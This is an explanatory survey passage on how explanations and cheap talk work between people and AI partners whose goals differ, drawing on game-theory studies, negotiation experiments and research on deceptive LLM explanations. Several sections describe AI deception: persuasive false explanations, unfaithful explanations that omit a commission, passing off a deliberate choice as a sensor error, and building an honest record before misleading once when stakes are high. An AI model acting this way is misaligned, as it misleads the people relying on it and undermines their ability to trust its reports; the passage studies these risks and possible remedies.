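Even an AI that has adopted human values has to keep adjusting to them. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 172 papers, defines value alignment as an ongoing process that also has to balance conflicting demands from different groups. The scout game had one commander, whose value function stayed the same throughout. If the commander's priorities changed halfway, correct feedback would at first contradict the scouts' estimate of those priorities. If there were two commanders who wanted different things, even perfect estimates of both value functions would not determine which path to take.

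## Do explanations help when each side keeps its own interests?

The scouts in the exploration game changed their plans as they learned what the commander valued. An AI that acts for a landlord or a rival company has no reason to do the same, however clearly both sides explain themselves. An explanation could still help the person and the AI reach an agreement that both prefer to no agreement, or give them a reason to keep to it. Knowing the partner's goal may not be enough for that, because a person can know what a partner wants and still not know what it will do next.

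### A dilemma with nothing to hide

The prisoner's dilemma shows this problem in its simplest form. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) uses a version with these payoffs to illustrate its method. The human's points come first.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Human cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
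| Human defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any round, the human and the AI each earn more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. When the game repeats, each player can make their cooperation depend on the other's, so mutual cooperation becomes possible. Both players know all the payoffs, so unlike players in the revelation games, neither has a private goal to disclose. Each needs to know whether the other intends to cooperate and how the other would respond to a defection.

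Crandall and colleagues first compared 25 existing algorithms in a wide range of two-player games. The best all-round performer, S++, cooperated well with copies of itself, but it reached the cooperative outcome with people in fewer than 30% of rounds. People did not cooperate consistently with one another either. *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014) reported a similar result from an earlier test of S++ in four games. Copies of S++ earned more the longer they played each other, while pairs of people often failed to find a compromise that would have benefited both.

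### Turning an algorithm's state into messages

S++ chooses among 13 strategies that it computes from the payoffs before the game. Five of these offer the partner a deal and punish any departure from it. One deal might be that both players always cooperate. A deal that favors the AI might alternate between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only the human cooperates, which would give the AI an average of 4 points per round and the human 1.5.

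To choose, S++ keeps an estimate of the average payoff it can achieve, called its aspiration level, and considers only strategies that could reach that level. After following a strategy for several rounds, it updates the estimate:

New aspiration = w × old aspiration + (1 − w) × average payoff in those rounds

Suppose the aspiration is 4 and w is 0.8. Mutual cooperation is worth only 3, so S++ tries for more. If the human refuses and both players earn 1 point a round, the aspiration falls to 3.4 after the first attempt and 2.92 after the second, so mutual cooperation now meets it.

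Each strategy follows a logic that people can understand, so Crandall and colleagues could attach messages to it. The result, S#, plays like S++ but can also talk. For a strategy that makes an offer, the messages follow the state of the deal:

- At the start, S# proposes a joint plan and threatens to punish the partner for departing from it.
- If the partner keeps to the plan, S# sends praise.
- If the partner departs from it, S# complains, and if the partner gained by doing so, it announces a punishment.
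- During the punishment, S# sends messages expressing pleasure at the partner's losses.
- Afterwards, it tells the partner that they are forgiven and proposes the plan again.

The punishment lasts until the partner has earned less than they would have by cooperating. In the game above, a human who defects while S# cooperates gets 5 points instead of 3. S# then defects too, which holds the human to at most 1 point per round. After one round of punishment, the human has 6 points, the same as from two rounds of cooperation. After a second, they have 7 instead of 9, so the punishment ends.

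The messages explain S#'s behaviour by giving its plan and the reason for a punishment. They are cheap talk, the game-theory term for non-binding messages, but S# usually does what it proposes because the software takes the proposals from the strategy S# is about to follow.

If the human proposes mutual cooperation and S#'s aspiration is 3 or less, S# considers only strategies that fit the proposal. It becomes less responsive to partners who don't follow through on their own proposals, and it stops talking to partners who repeatedly ignore its proposals.

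### What changed when the players could talk

In the final study, 66 people played the prisoner's dilemma and two games with other payoff structures, sometimes with each other and sometimes with S#. The screen did not show whether the partner was a person. In some games, both players could choose messages from a fixed list before each round.

Messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether the human's partner was S# or another person. Mutual cooperation was strongly correlated with a player's payoff (0.91). People rated S#'s intentions about as clear as those of human partners, although S# sent more threats and hateful messages and less praise than people did.

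The messages helped much more here than in the cooking games, where players shared a score. Players here read the messages before choosing, so reading didn't compete with the task. They also learned something from the messages that they couldn't see for themselves, because the partner hadn't chosen yet.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's explanations, because people could also send messages and S# changed its play in response. An early version that sent messages but ignored the replies gives a better indication. Crandall and colleagues tested it in a game in which two players take turns choosing from nine blocks, and each tries to collect the most valuable set of three. The AI earned substantially more with human partners when it could send messages, so its messages seem to have helped on their own. But they combined proposals, threats and reasons. To find out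 what the reasons contributed, an experimenter would need a group that received only the proposals.

Reaching an agreement was also easier than keeping it. Once S# and its partner had cooperated for two straight rounds, S# usually continued, but many people defected and almost always earned less as a result. Many participants also broke their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had kept their promises and continued cooperating once both players had started, pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S#.

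*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a follow-up to this work, suggests why players struggle to agree without messages. In its resource-sharing game, two players can settle for a fair arrangement that is safe but wasteful, or try for another fair one that is better but riskier. A message might make the better arrangement look safer if the other player believes it.

### When a partner's move is ambiguous

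Experiments with people on both sides show more directly how talk can reduce uncertainty about motives. In some repeated games, chance occasionally changes a player's move, so someone who chose to cooperate appears to have defected. A partner who sees only the move may punish an accident. *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, by Aréchar, Dreber and colleagues, cites earlier findings that such errors reduce cooperation when players can't see each other's intentions, and that cooperation rises when they can.

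They then tested whether people could get the same benefit by telling each other what they intended. This cheap talk increased cooperation when the return from cooperating was high. When the return was low, it at first reduced cooperation. Stating an intention can clear up a misunderstanding between players who already have good reason to cooperate, but it doesn't give other players a reason to do so.

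This may also apply to an AI whose moves are hard to interpret. If a delivery robot blocks a competitor's path because its sensor failed, telling the competitor about the failure could prevent retaliation. But if the robot blocked the path to arrive first, an honest explanation would confirm the competitor's suspicion.

### Partners that can say anything

S# could send only the messages on its list. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), people and GPT-4 agents could write freely before playing the prisoner's dilemma. The 1,152 participants, all students in China, played ten rounds and earned money for their points. They had a new partner in every round, so they could not build a relationship with a partner or punish one later.

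Some participants played with other people, and the rest played with AI agents that had been given one of three instructions. Selfish agents pursued only their own points, cooperative agents tried to maximise the joint result, and fair agents balanced the two while slightly favouring themselves. The main results come from participants who knew whether their partners were people or machines.

| Partner | Participants' cooperation, compared with human partners | The agent's own promises |
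|---|---|---|
| Fair agent | No significant difference | Occasionally broken |
| Cooperative agent | About 0.5 standard deviations lower | Consistently kept |
| Selfish agent | About 1 standard deviation lower | Frequently broken |

People often agreed to cooperate with each of the three kinds of agent, but then broke their promises more often than they did with human partners. They rated the cooperative agents' messages as clearer, more concrete and more courteous than the fair agents', yet cooperated less with the cooperative agents. Good messages were therefore not enough to stop people from exploiting a generous partner.

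People cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises, but the broken promises may not be the cause. The instructions affected both what the agents said and what they did, so either could be responsible. The experiment shows that an agent's objective matters even when the agent can talk fluently. It doesn't show whether the agent's explanations help, because Wang and colleagues didn't include agents that kept silent or made proposals without giving reasons.

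### Why a Diplomacy move needs more explaining

When there are several other players, a person also has to decide whom to cooperate with, and helping one may harm another. This is one reason researchers use Diplomacy as a testbed. Each of its seven players controls a European power before the First World War and tries to capture 18 strategic locations. They all move at the same time. In one version, players can negotiate in words, and in the other, called no-press, they can communicate only through their moves.

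*Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) presents explanations that cover the relations between players that a move signals. Suppose that in the board game Diplomacy, Austria helps Turkey defend Constantinople against Italy and attacks Venice in the same turn. This signals friendship to Turkey and hostility to Italy, and both will respond in later turns. An explanation that gave only the benefit to Austria would leave out these signals.

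Their program needs a simulator of the game, a model of how each player chooses moves, and a value function that estimates each player's prospects from a given position. To explain Austria's move, it fixes that move, draws moves for the other players from their models and calculates the next position. It repeats this many times and takes an average for each player:

Value of the move to a player = average of (reward this turn + γ × estimated value of the next position)

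Here γ (gamma) sets how much future rewards count. The explanation shows the result for all seven players, so the human can see who gains and who loses. It also forecasts how the other players will act by showing the most common move each one made in these simulations.

To identify friends and enemies, the program runs the simulations again without fixing Austria's move, then calculates how closely each pair of players' results rise and fall together. Suppose three simulations give Austria 4, 5 and 6 points, Turkey 2, 3 and 4, and Italy 7, 5 and 3. Austria's results have a correlation of +1 with Turkey's and −1 with Italy's, so the program would treat Turkey as a friend and Italy as an enemy. This method can be misleading, because Austria and Turkey would also do well or badly together if a third power were attacking both. But on 30 positions, the program's rankings matched two human players'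 choices of friends and enemies better than random rankings did.

### Three suspects and their messages

Orner and colleagues also tried the method in a game with conversation. Three GPT-4 agents play robbery suspects who exchange private messages, then each declares the other two innocent or guilty. Each gets 5 years in prison if everyone says innocent, and 20 if everyone says guilty. If two agents clear each other and blame the third, they go free and the third gets 20 years.

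The researchers gave the agents different personalities. In one test, the program estimated what would happen if a shrewd politician sent a friendly or a hostile message to a trusting, honest agent. The third suspect was a con artist.

| Message | Politician's expected years | Honest agent's expected years | Con artist's expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| Hostile | 14 | 18 | 0 |

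The friendly message helps the politician because it makes an alliance more likely. An explanation that left out the con artist would not show why the alliance is worth so much. The con artist blamed both of the others in 31 of 40 games and received 660 years in total. The politician and the honest agent usually cleared each other, and received totals of 140 and 120 years respectively.

Forecasting what such agents will say is harder than forecasting moves on a map. Orner and colleagues made their forecasts from the model's most likely wording at each step. In one case, this predicted an outcome that never occurred when they let the wording vary, so they left forecasts of the other agents' actions out of the user study for this game.

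### Judging a move is not playing it

In the two user studies, people compared a stronger and a weaker option, answered questions, read an explanation and answered the questions again. The analysis covered 23 Diplomacy players and 33 computer science students who judged messages in the robbery game. The table gives the share of answers that changed in each direction. The Diplomacy figures are for the explanation that combined all three kinds of information.

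| Question | Changed as expected | Changed the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy: willingness to choose the stronger move | 65% | 0% |
| Diplomacy: willingness to choose the weaker move | 57% | 13% |
| Diplomacy: own understanding of the effect on friends and enemies | 41% | 5% |
| Robbery: which message to send | 73% | 5% |
| Robbery: which agent is friendlier | 59% | 9% |
| Robbery: own understanding of a message's influence | 30% | 8% |

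All of these changes were statistically significant. When Diplomacy players saw only the other players' likely moves, 23% reported a better understanding of friends and enemies, which was not a significant improvement. Information about shared and opposing interests therefore seems to have helped in a way that a forecast of moves did not.

The participants only judged options and never played them, so the studies can't show whether explanations would improve anyone's results. The studies also had no control group that reconsidered its answers without an explanation. The "stronger" option was the one that the program's own simulations favoured, and the explanation displayed those estimates, so people who changed their minds may only have accepted them. GPT-4 agents did much the same, choosing the favoured message about 90% of the time with the explanation and 47% without it.

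The explanation also came from a program advising the player's own side, and Orner and colleagues didn't test explanations from a rival. If the AI controlling Turkey gave Austria the same figures about its own move, it would reveal how much it expected to gain and whom it considered an enemy. That might make an alliance easier to form, but it would also help Austria decide when to attack.

### Negotiating with an AI landlord

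Negotiators often find it hardest to know what the other side would accept. In *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), 32 people acted as tenants and negotiated a lease with GPT-4 as the landlord. The two sides had no joint task and GPT-4 was instructed to maximise its own score, so it was a counterpart rather than a teammate. Both sides could still gain from a well-designed lease.

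Participants negotiated one, three, five or seven issues at a time, each with seven options, and could earn a bonus for doing well. Each side saw only its own points. These are four of the seven options for the utilities included in the rent:

| Option | Tenant's points | Landlord's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. None | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 4. All except electricity | 55 | 65 | 120 |
| 6. All utilities and cleaning | 100 | 35 | 135 |
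| 7. All-inclusive | 110 | 20 | 130 |

The middle option gives the tenant and landlord 15 fewer points between them than option 6, even though it looks like a natural compromise. The tenant can't work this out from their own points. With seven issues, they have to keep track of 49 options while guessing which ones the landlord might accept.

The visual aid was meant to take over this work. Its grid had a row for each issue and a column for each option, with green shading for options that the landlord seemed likely to accept and that were also good for the tenant. A coloured bar below the grid showed how close the two sides were to a deal and which side the likely deal favoured.

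The aid had no access to the landlord's points, so it estimated the landlord's limits from the landlord's offers. In simplified form, it first treated all seven options as equally likely to be acceptable. When the landlord proposed one, the aid multiplied that option's probability by 0.8, its neighbours' by 0.4 and the others' by 0.1, then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1.

| | Option 4 | Options 3 and 5 | Options 1, 2, 6 and 7 |
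|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14% | 14% each | 14% each |
| Landlord proposes option 4 | 40% | 20% each | 5% each |
| Landlord proposes option 4 again | 64% | 16% each | 1% each |

The full calculation also gives less weight to options outside the range of the landlord's past offers, and to offers from a landlord that behaves inconsistently.

### How the number of issues affected the result

Every participant negotiated at all four issue counts without the aid, then at all four with it. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai measured the tenant's score as a percentage of the highest possible score, which makes short and long negotiations comparable.

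| Issues | Tenant's score without the aid | Tenant's score with the aid | How much closer the aid brought deals to the most efficient ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting level | Starting level | 0.1 points |
| 3 | No significant change from 1 issue | No significant change | 5.5 points |
| 5 | 1.1 standard deviations lower than with 3 | No significant change | 8.9 points |
| 7 | A further 1.0 lower than with 5 | No significant change | 12.4 points |

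The last column measures the distance to deals where neither side could do better without making the other worse off. The tenant and landlord's combined score was also higher with the aid, so the tenants didn't simply take points from the landlord. People reported less mental effort and more confidence, especially when negotiating five or seven issues.

Practice could account for some of the improvement, because the negotiations with the aid always came second. The paper also contradicts itself about whether negotiations took more or less time with the aid.

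These results suggest that information about a counterpart's limits is most useful when there are too many options to track unaided. But the aid estimated those limits from the landlord's behaviour, not from explanations the landlord gave. It also assumed that the landlord's offers reflected its real limits. If the landlord kept proposing to include no utilities, the aid would treat the generous options as out of reach, even if the landlord would eventually have accepted them.

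The landlord was instructed to justify its proposals, both with and without the aid. When tenants had only the chat, their scores still fell as the number of issues rose. The experiment had no landlord that made offers without giving reasons, so it can't show whether the justifications helped tenants, hurt them or made no difference.

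## When does an explanation from a teammate with other goals mislead?

When an AI landlord explains why it wants a certain lease, the tenant has to decide whether to believe it. The landlord may know things that the tenant doesn't, and it gains if the tenant accepts a worse deal. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), an economics paper, analyses this kind of problem. In its model, a sender with private information sends a cheap-talk message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Under certain assumptions, the messages carry more information the closer the two players' preferences are.

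### What a free message can tell the human

Suppose only the AI in the route game knows the probability p of injury on the fast route, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The AI can send a message such as "low danger", and the human then chooses the route. A human with a health weight of 0.8 prefers the fast route only if p is below 0.1. Without a message, they have only the average p of 0.5 to go on, so they always take the safe route, with a loss of 1.2.

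An AI with the same weights as the human has no reason to mislead. It sends "low danger" when p is below 0.1, the human follows the message, and their average cost falls to 1.16. The gain is small because the fast route is rarely better.

An AI with a health weight of 0.7 prefers the fast route whenever p is below about 0.17. At p = 0.15, it prefers that the human take a route they would refuse if they knew the danger. Having the AI report exact figures doesn't solve this problem, because if the human believed a report of 5%, the AI would report 5% whenever p was below 0.17. Any encouraging message therefore tells the human only that p is between 0 and 0.17. The average is about 0.086, which is still below the human's cutoff of 0.1, so the human does better to follow the message.

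Crawford and Sobel found the same pattern in their more general model. The sender in effect divides the possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the proof that such outcomes exist and supplied a correct one.

| AI's health weight | Sends "low danger" when p is below | Average p after that message | Human's average cost if they follow |
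|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.086 | 1.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 1.27 |
| 0.2 | Always sends it | 0.50 | 4.40 |

The message stops being useful when the AI's weight falls below two-thirds. At a weight of 0.6, for example, the human does better to ignore the message and take the safe route, at a loss of 1.2. An AI with a weight of 0.2 wants the fast route even if injury is certain, so it always sends "low danger" and the human learns nothing.

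### When people misjudge the AI's weights

A rational human who knows the AI's weights can have bad luck in a single round, but doesn't lose on average by listening. They can lose if they get the weights wrong. A human who assumes that the AI shares their priorities will take "low danger" to mean an average risk of 5% and follow it every time. If the AI's weight is really 0.6, they are slightly worse off than with no message. If it is 0.2, they lose more than three and a half times as much.

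Doubt about the weights can also make honest messages useless. Suppose the human knows that the AI's weight is either 0.8 or 0.2, but not which. Following an AI with weight 0.8 leaves them 0.04 better off per round on average, while following one with weight 0.2 leaves them 3.2 worse off. They should therefore act on a "low danger" message only if they are at least 98.8% sure that the AI shares their weights. Someone who was 95% sure should ignore the message, even though it would probably come from an AI with no reason to mislead them.

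Real people seem less suspicious than the theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports an experiment in which senders' messages revealed more than the theory allows, and receivers relied on them more. Average payoffs were still very close to the theoretical prediction. The receivers' extra trust may have done little harm because the senders were also more truthful than they needed to be. An AI that only maximises its own score may not be as truthful, so people who trust it as much could lose more.

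### Honest reasons can cost trust

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) describes a military game built around a similar conflict between speed and safety. Forty-four students scouted a virtual forest and a virtual village for enemy troops, while a partner with an explosives detector led the way. Half had a human partner and half had a robot, which an experimenter secretly controlled from the next room.

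In each of two missions, an explosive went off a few metres ahead of the participant, and the partner later explained why. In one mission, the partner said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time. Participants rated the partner's ability, benevolence (acting in the participant's interest) and integrity from 1 to 5.

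| | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensor failure** | | | |
| Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Deliberate choice** | | | |
| Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

All three ratings recovered significantly after the partner blamed its sensor. When the partner admitted that it had made a choice, only the ability rating recovered, and the benevolence rating fell further. The pattern was the same for human and robot partners.

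The fall in perceived benevolence was a reasonable response to a partner that had put speed before safety. Kox and colleagues point out that such information can help people judge how much to trust a partner. But the result suggests that a partner could also regain trust by passing off a choice as an error. An AI with a health weight of 0.2 that blamed its sensor would look well-meaning, and the human might keep following it along the fast route.

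The size of the difference is less certain. In the sensor explanation, the partner admitted giving wrong advice, which may have worked as an apology. The other explanation had no such admission. Every mission included an explanation, so some of the recovery could have come from the passing of time. Participants also couldn't reply to the partner, and the study measured their opinions, not their results. Their willingness to take the partner on another mission did not differ significantly between the two explanations.

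How people respond to an explanation also depends on what the AI did. Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024), in *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, had 156 people judge scenarios in which a human or AI teammate did something questionable. Explanations increased trust in an AI that had disobeyed an order but reduced trust in one that had lied. A good reason for disobeying may show that the order was mistaken, but even a good reason for lying confirms that the AI is willing to say false things, and the explanation could be false too. Participants judged scenarios rather than playing with these teammates, so the study can't show whether they would have followed the AI's next advice.

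### Persuasive reasons for false claims

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), the AI had no goal of its own but often argued for the wrong answer. It can therefore stand in for a partner that benefits when people believe something false.

The 589 participants, all in the United States, rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. About half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdicts, and the other also saw explanations written by GPT-3, a language model far weaker than those of 2026. To get explanations for wrong verdicts, the researchers had the model complete the sentence "This is TRUE because..." for a false headline, or the opposite for a true one. They selected explanations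 that were relevant and not repetitive.

Wrong verdicts from the AI moved people's beliefs in the wrong direction, and adding reasons moved them further. For false headlines, Danry and colleagues estimate that the reasons increased belief by an additional 0.32 points on the five-point scale. For true headlines, wrong verdicts with reasons reduced belief more than wrong verdicts alone.

The study's title refers to a second comparison, in which deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that ratings could move further in the wrong direction, since someone who already gives a true headline 4 out of 5 can go up by only one point but down by three. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison. The comparison between wrong verdicts with and without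 reasons is better evidence that explanations can mislead.

Participants who did well on a test of careful reasoning were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were more likely to believe a false headline after reading one. But participants rated false headlines 0.35 points lower when the explanation didn't logically support the verdict. Danry and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. This would not protect them from a valid argument with a false premise, such as one that an AI bases on a danger reading it has made up.

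The participants were paid by the hour and learned only at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive. A player who loses health after following bad advice has reason to doubt it much sooner, so the effect may be weaker in a game with repeated feedback.

An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also included about 600 people who judged trivia. One of its examples labels the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, and the explanation that the box is painted bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so at least one of the trivia labels was wrong, though the main results don't depend on this label.

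### A true statement that isn't the reason

Danry and colleagues define a deceptive explanation as one that justifies a false claim or argues against a true one, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. A language model can produce one by inventing a fact, reasoning badly, or being sycophantic, which means that training on people's ratings has made it favour answers that match the user's opinion. The reader may end up with the same false belief that deliberate deception would have caused.

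An explanation can also mislead when every statement in it is true. An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that produced the AI's choice. The decision-tree display in the Minecraft building game was faithful, but a language model's written reasons can leave out something that influenced the answer. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish such reliability failures from strategic deception, in which a participant misrepresents its intentions, discloses facts selectively or exploits another's beliefs.

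An experimenter can look for unfaithful explanations by changing only one input. Suppose the assistant whose provider earns a fee from Friday restaurant bookings recommends Friday in 80 of 100 test cases with the fee and in 50 of the same cases without it. The fee then accounts for at least 30 of the Friday recommendations. If only 5 of the 80 explanations mention the fee, at least 25 left out a factor that changed the outcome, even if their claim that the restaurant is quieter on Fridays was true.

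This test doesn't show whether the omission is strategic. The experimenter could add a third set of cases in which the same amount goes to the user as a discount. An assistant that mentions the discount but not the fee is leaving out the facts that would make the user object. That pattern could come from a plan to mislead or from training on texts in which sellers rarely mention their commissions. The user needs protection in either case, but a threat of punishment can deter only an AI that considers the consequences of its messages.

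### Claims the human can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the cheap-talk models that followed Crawford and Sobel with older work in which senders can withhold information but can't lie. Ruling out lies makes a large difference in the route game. Suppose the AI has a health weight of only 0.2 and can either show the human its actual danger reading or stay silent. It will show any reading below 0.1, because the human will then take the fast route, but it gains nothing by showing a higher one. A human who sees no reading can therefore conclude that the danger is at least 0.1 and take the safe route.

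The human's average cost is 1.16, the same as with an AI that shares their weights. So a partner whose free messages were worthless becomes as useful as an honest one, even though its goals have not changed.

For this to work, the human has to know that the AI has a reading and could show it. The user of the booking assistant doesn't know a fee exists, so they can't conclude anything when the assistant doesn't mention it. The AI must also be unable to choose which of several readings to show. If three sensors put the danger at 5%, 30% and 40%, an AI that shows only the first tells the truth but still misleads the human. Requiring it to show all three would prevent this.

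Checking facts won't reveal whether an explanation is faithful, since the restaurant may well be quieter on Fridays even if that isn't the AI's real reason. But a person who has all the relevant facts can apply their own priorities, so the AI's reason matters less. The user could decide whether a quieter restaurant justifies moving the dinner. In a fast game, players may not have time to check anything.

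### Disclosing the AI's objective

A human who knows that the AI's health weight is 0.6 can ignore its assurances about danger. If they know the weight is 0.8, they can follow those assurances, which wouldn't be safe if there were even a small chance that the weight was 0.2. Disclosing the weight therefore also benefits an AI that shares the human's goals, because people can then believe what it says.

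People can't rely on the AI's own description of its objective, because an AI with a weight of 0.2 would claim a weight of 0.8 if people believed it. Someone else has to vouch for the description, such as an experimenter who set the weights or an auditor who can inspect the program. Language models are harder to vouch for, because training may have given them tendencies that aren't in the instructions an auditor can read.

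Companies may also have little reason to disclose such an objective voluntarily. The partner in Kox and colleagues' game lost goodwill by admitting that it had put speed first, and a provider competing for users could expect the same. But in the revelation games, where the software allowed only true disclosures, the agent SIGAL gained about as much when it revealed its goal as when it hid it.

### A record over many rounds

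When people play with the same AI repeatedly, they can compare its messages with what happened. People could check S#'s messages this way in the prisoner's dilemma, and its moves usually matched its proposals. In the route game, suppose the human takes a route the AI calls "low danger" ten times. If the AI shares their weights, they have a 60% chance of never getting hurt. If the AI's weight is 0.2, the chance is about 0.1%, so a few rounds are usually enough to expose the different weight.

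Smaller differences take longer to detect. With an AI whose weight is 0.6, the human would still get through ten trips unharmed 24% of the time, and even an honest AI's advice sometimes leads to an injury. The human would learn faster if the game showed the true danger after each round, because a single reading of 0.2 after a "low danger" message would reveal the AI's different standard. The game would have to show the danger even when the human took the safe route, or the human would learn nothing from those rounds.

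Mirsky and colleagues note that reputation models can combine a person's own experience with reports from others, which helps someone meeting an AI for the first time. But an AI that plans ahead could build a good record by sending accurate messages while little is at stake, then mislead the human once when a lot is. A record of accurate claims is also little help in judging what facts the AI left out.

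### Penalties for false statements

A penalty can make honesty the better choice for an AI with other goals. Suppose the AI loses points whenever it sends "low danger" and p is at least 0.1. By persuading the human to take the fast route, it saves 4 minutes, which it weights at 1 − w, and risks an expected loss of 10p health points, which it weights at w. Its gain is therefore:

Gain from persuading the human = 4(1 − w) − 10pw

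The AI gains most from lying at p = 0.1, where the gain is 4 − 5w points. To prevent every false message, the penalty must exceed that gain, which is 0.5 points for an AI with a health weight of 0.7, 1 point for a weight of 0.6 and 3 points for a weight of 0.2. If the experimenter detects only one false message in four, each threshold is four times as large, so the last becomes 12 points.

A small penalty for false messages may achieve nothing. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) extends Crawford and Sobel's model by adding a penalty for falsifying some messages. As that penalty shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to one with no penalty at all. In the route game, an AI with a weight of 0.2 that faced a penalty of 2 points would still send "low danger" at any risk below 0.6. The average risk after that message would be 0.3, and the human would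 be right to ignore it.

The penalty also has to be part of the AI's objective. A planning program that subtracts the points will take the penalty into account, but telling a language model that it will lose points may not have the same effect. A rule against false statements also leaves the AI free to choose which true ones to make. Another approach, which Mirsky and colleagues point to, is to design the rules so that truthful reporting is the AI's best strategy and nobody has to catch it lying. In the route game, the simplest such rule would be to score the AI by the human's costs, though that works by removing the difference in goals.
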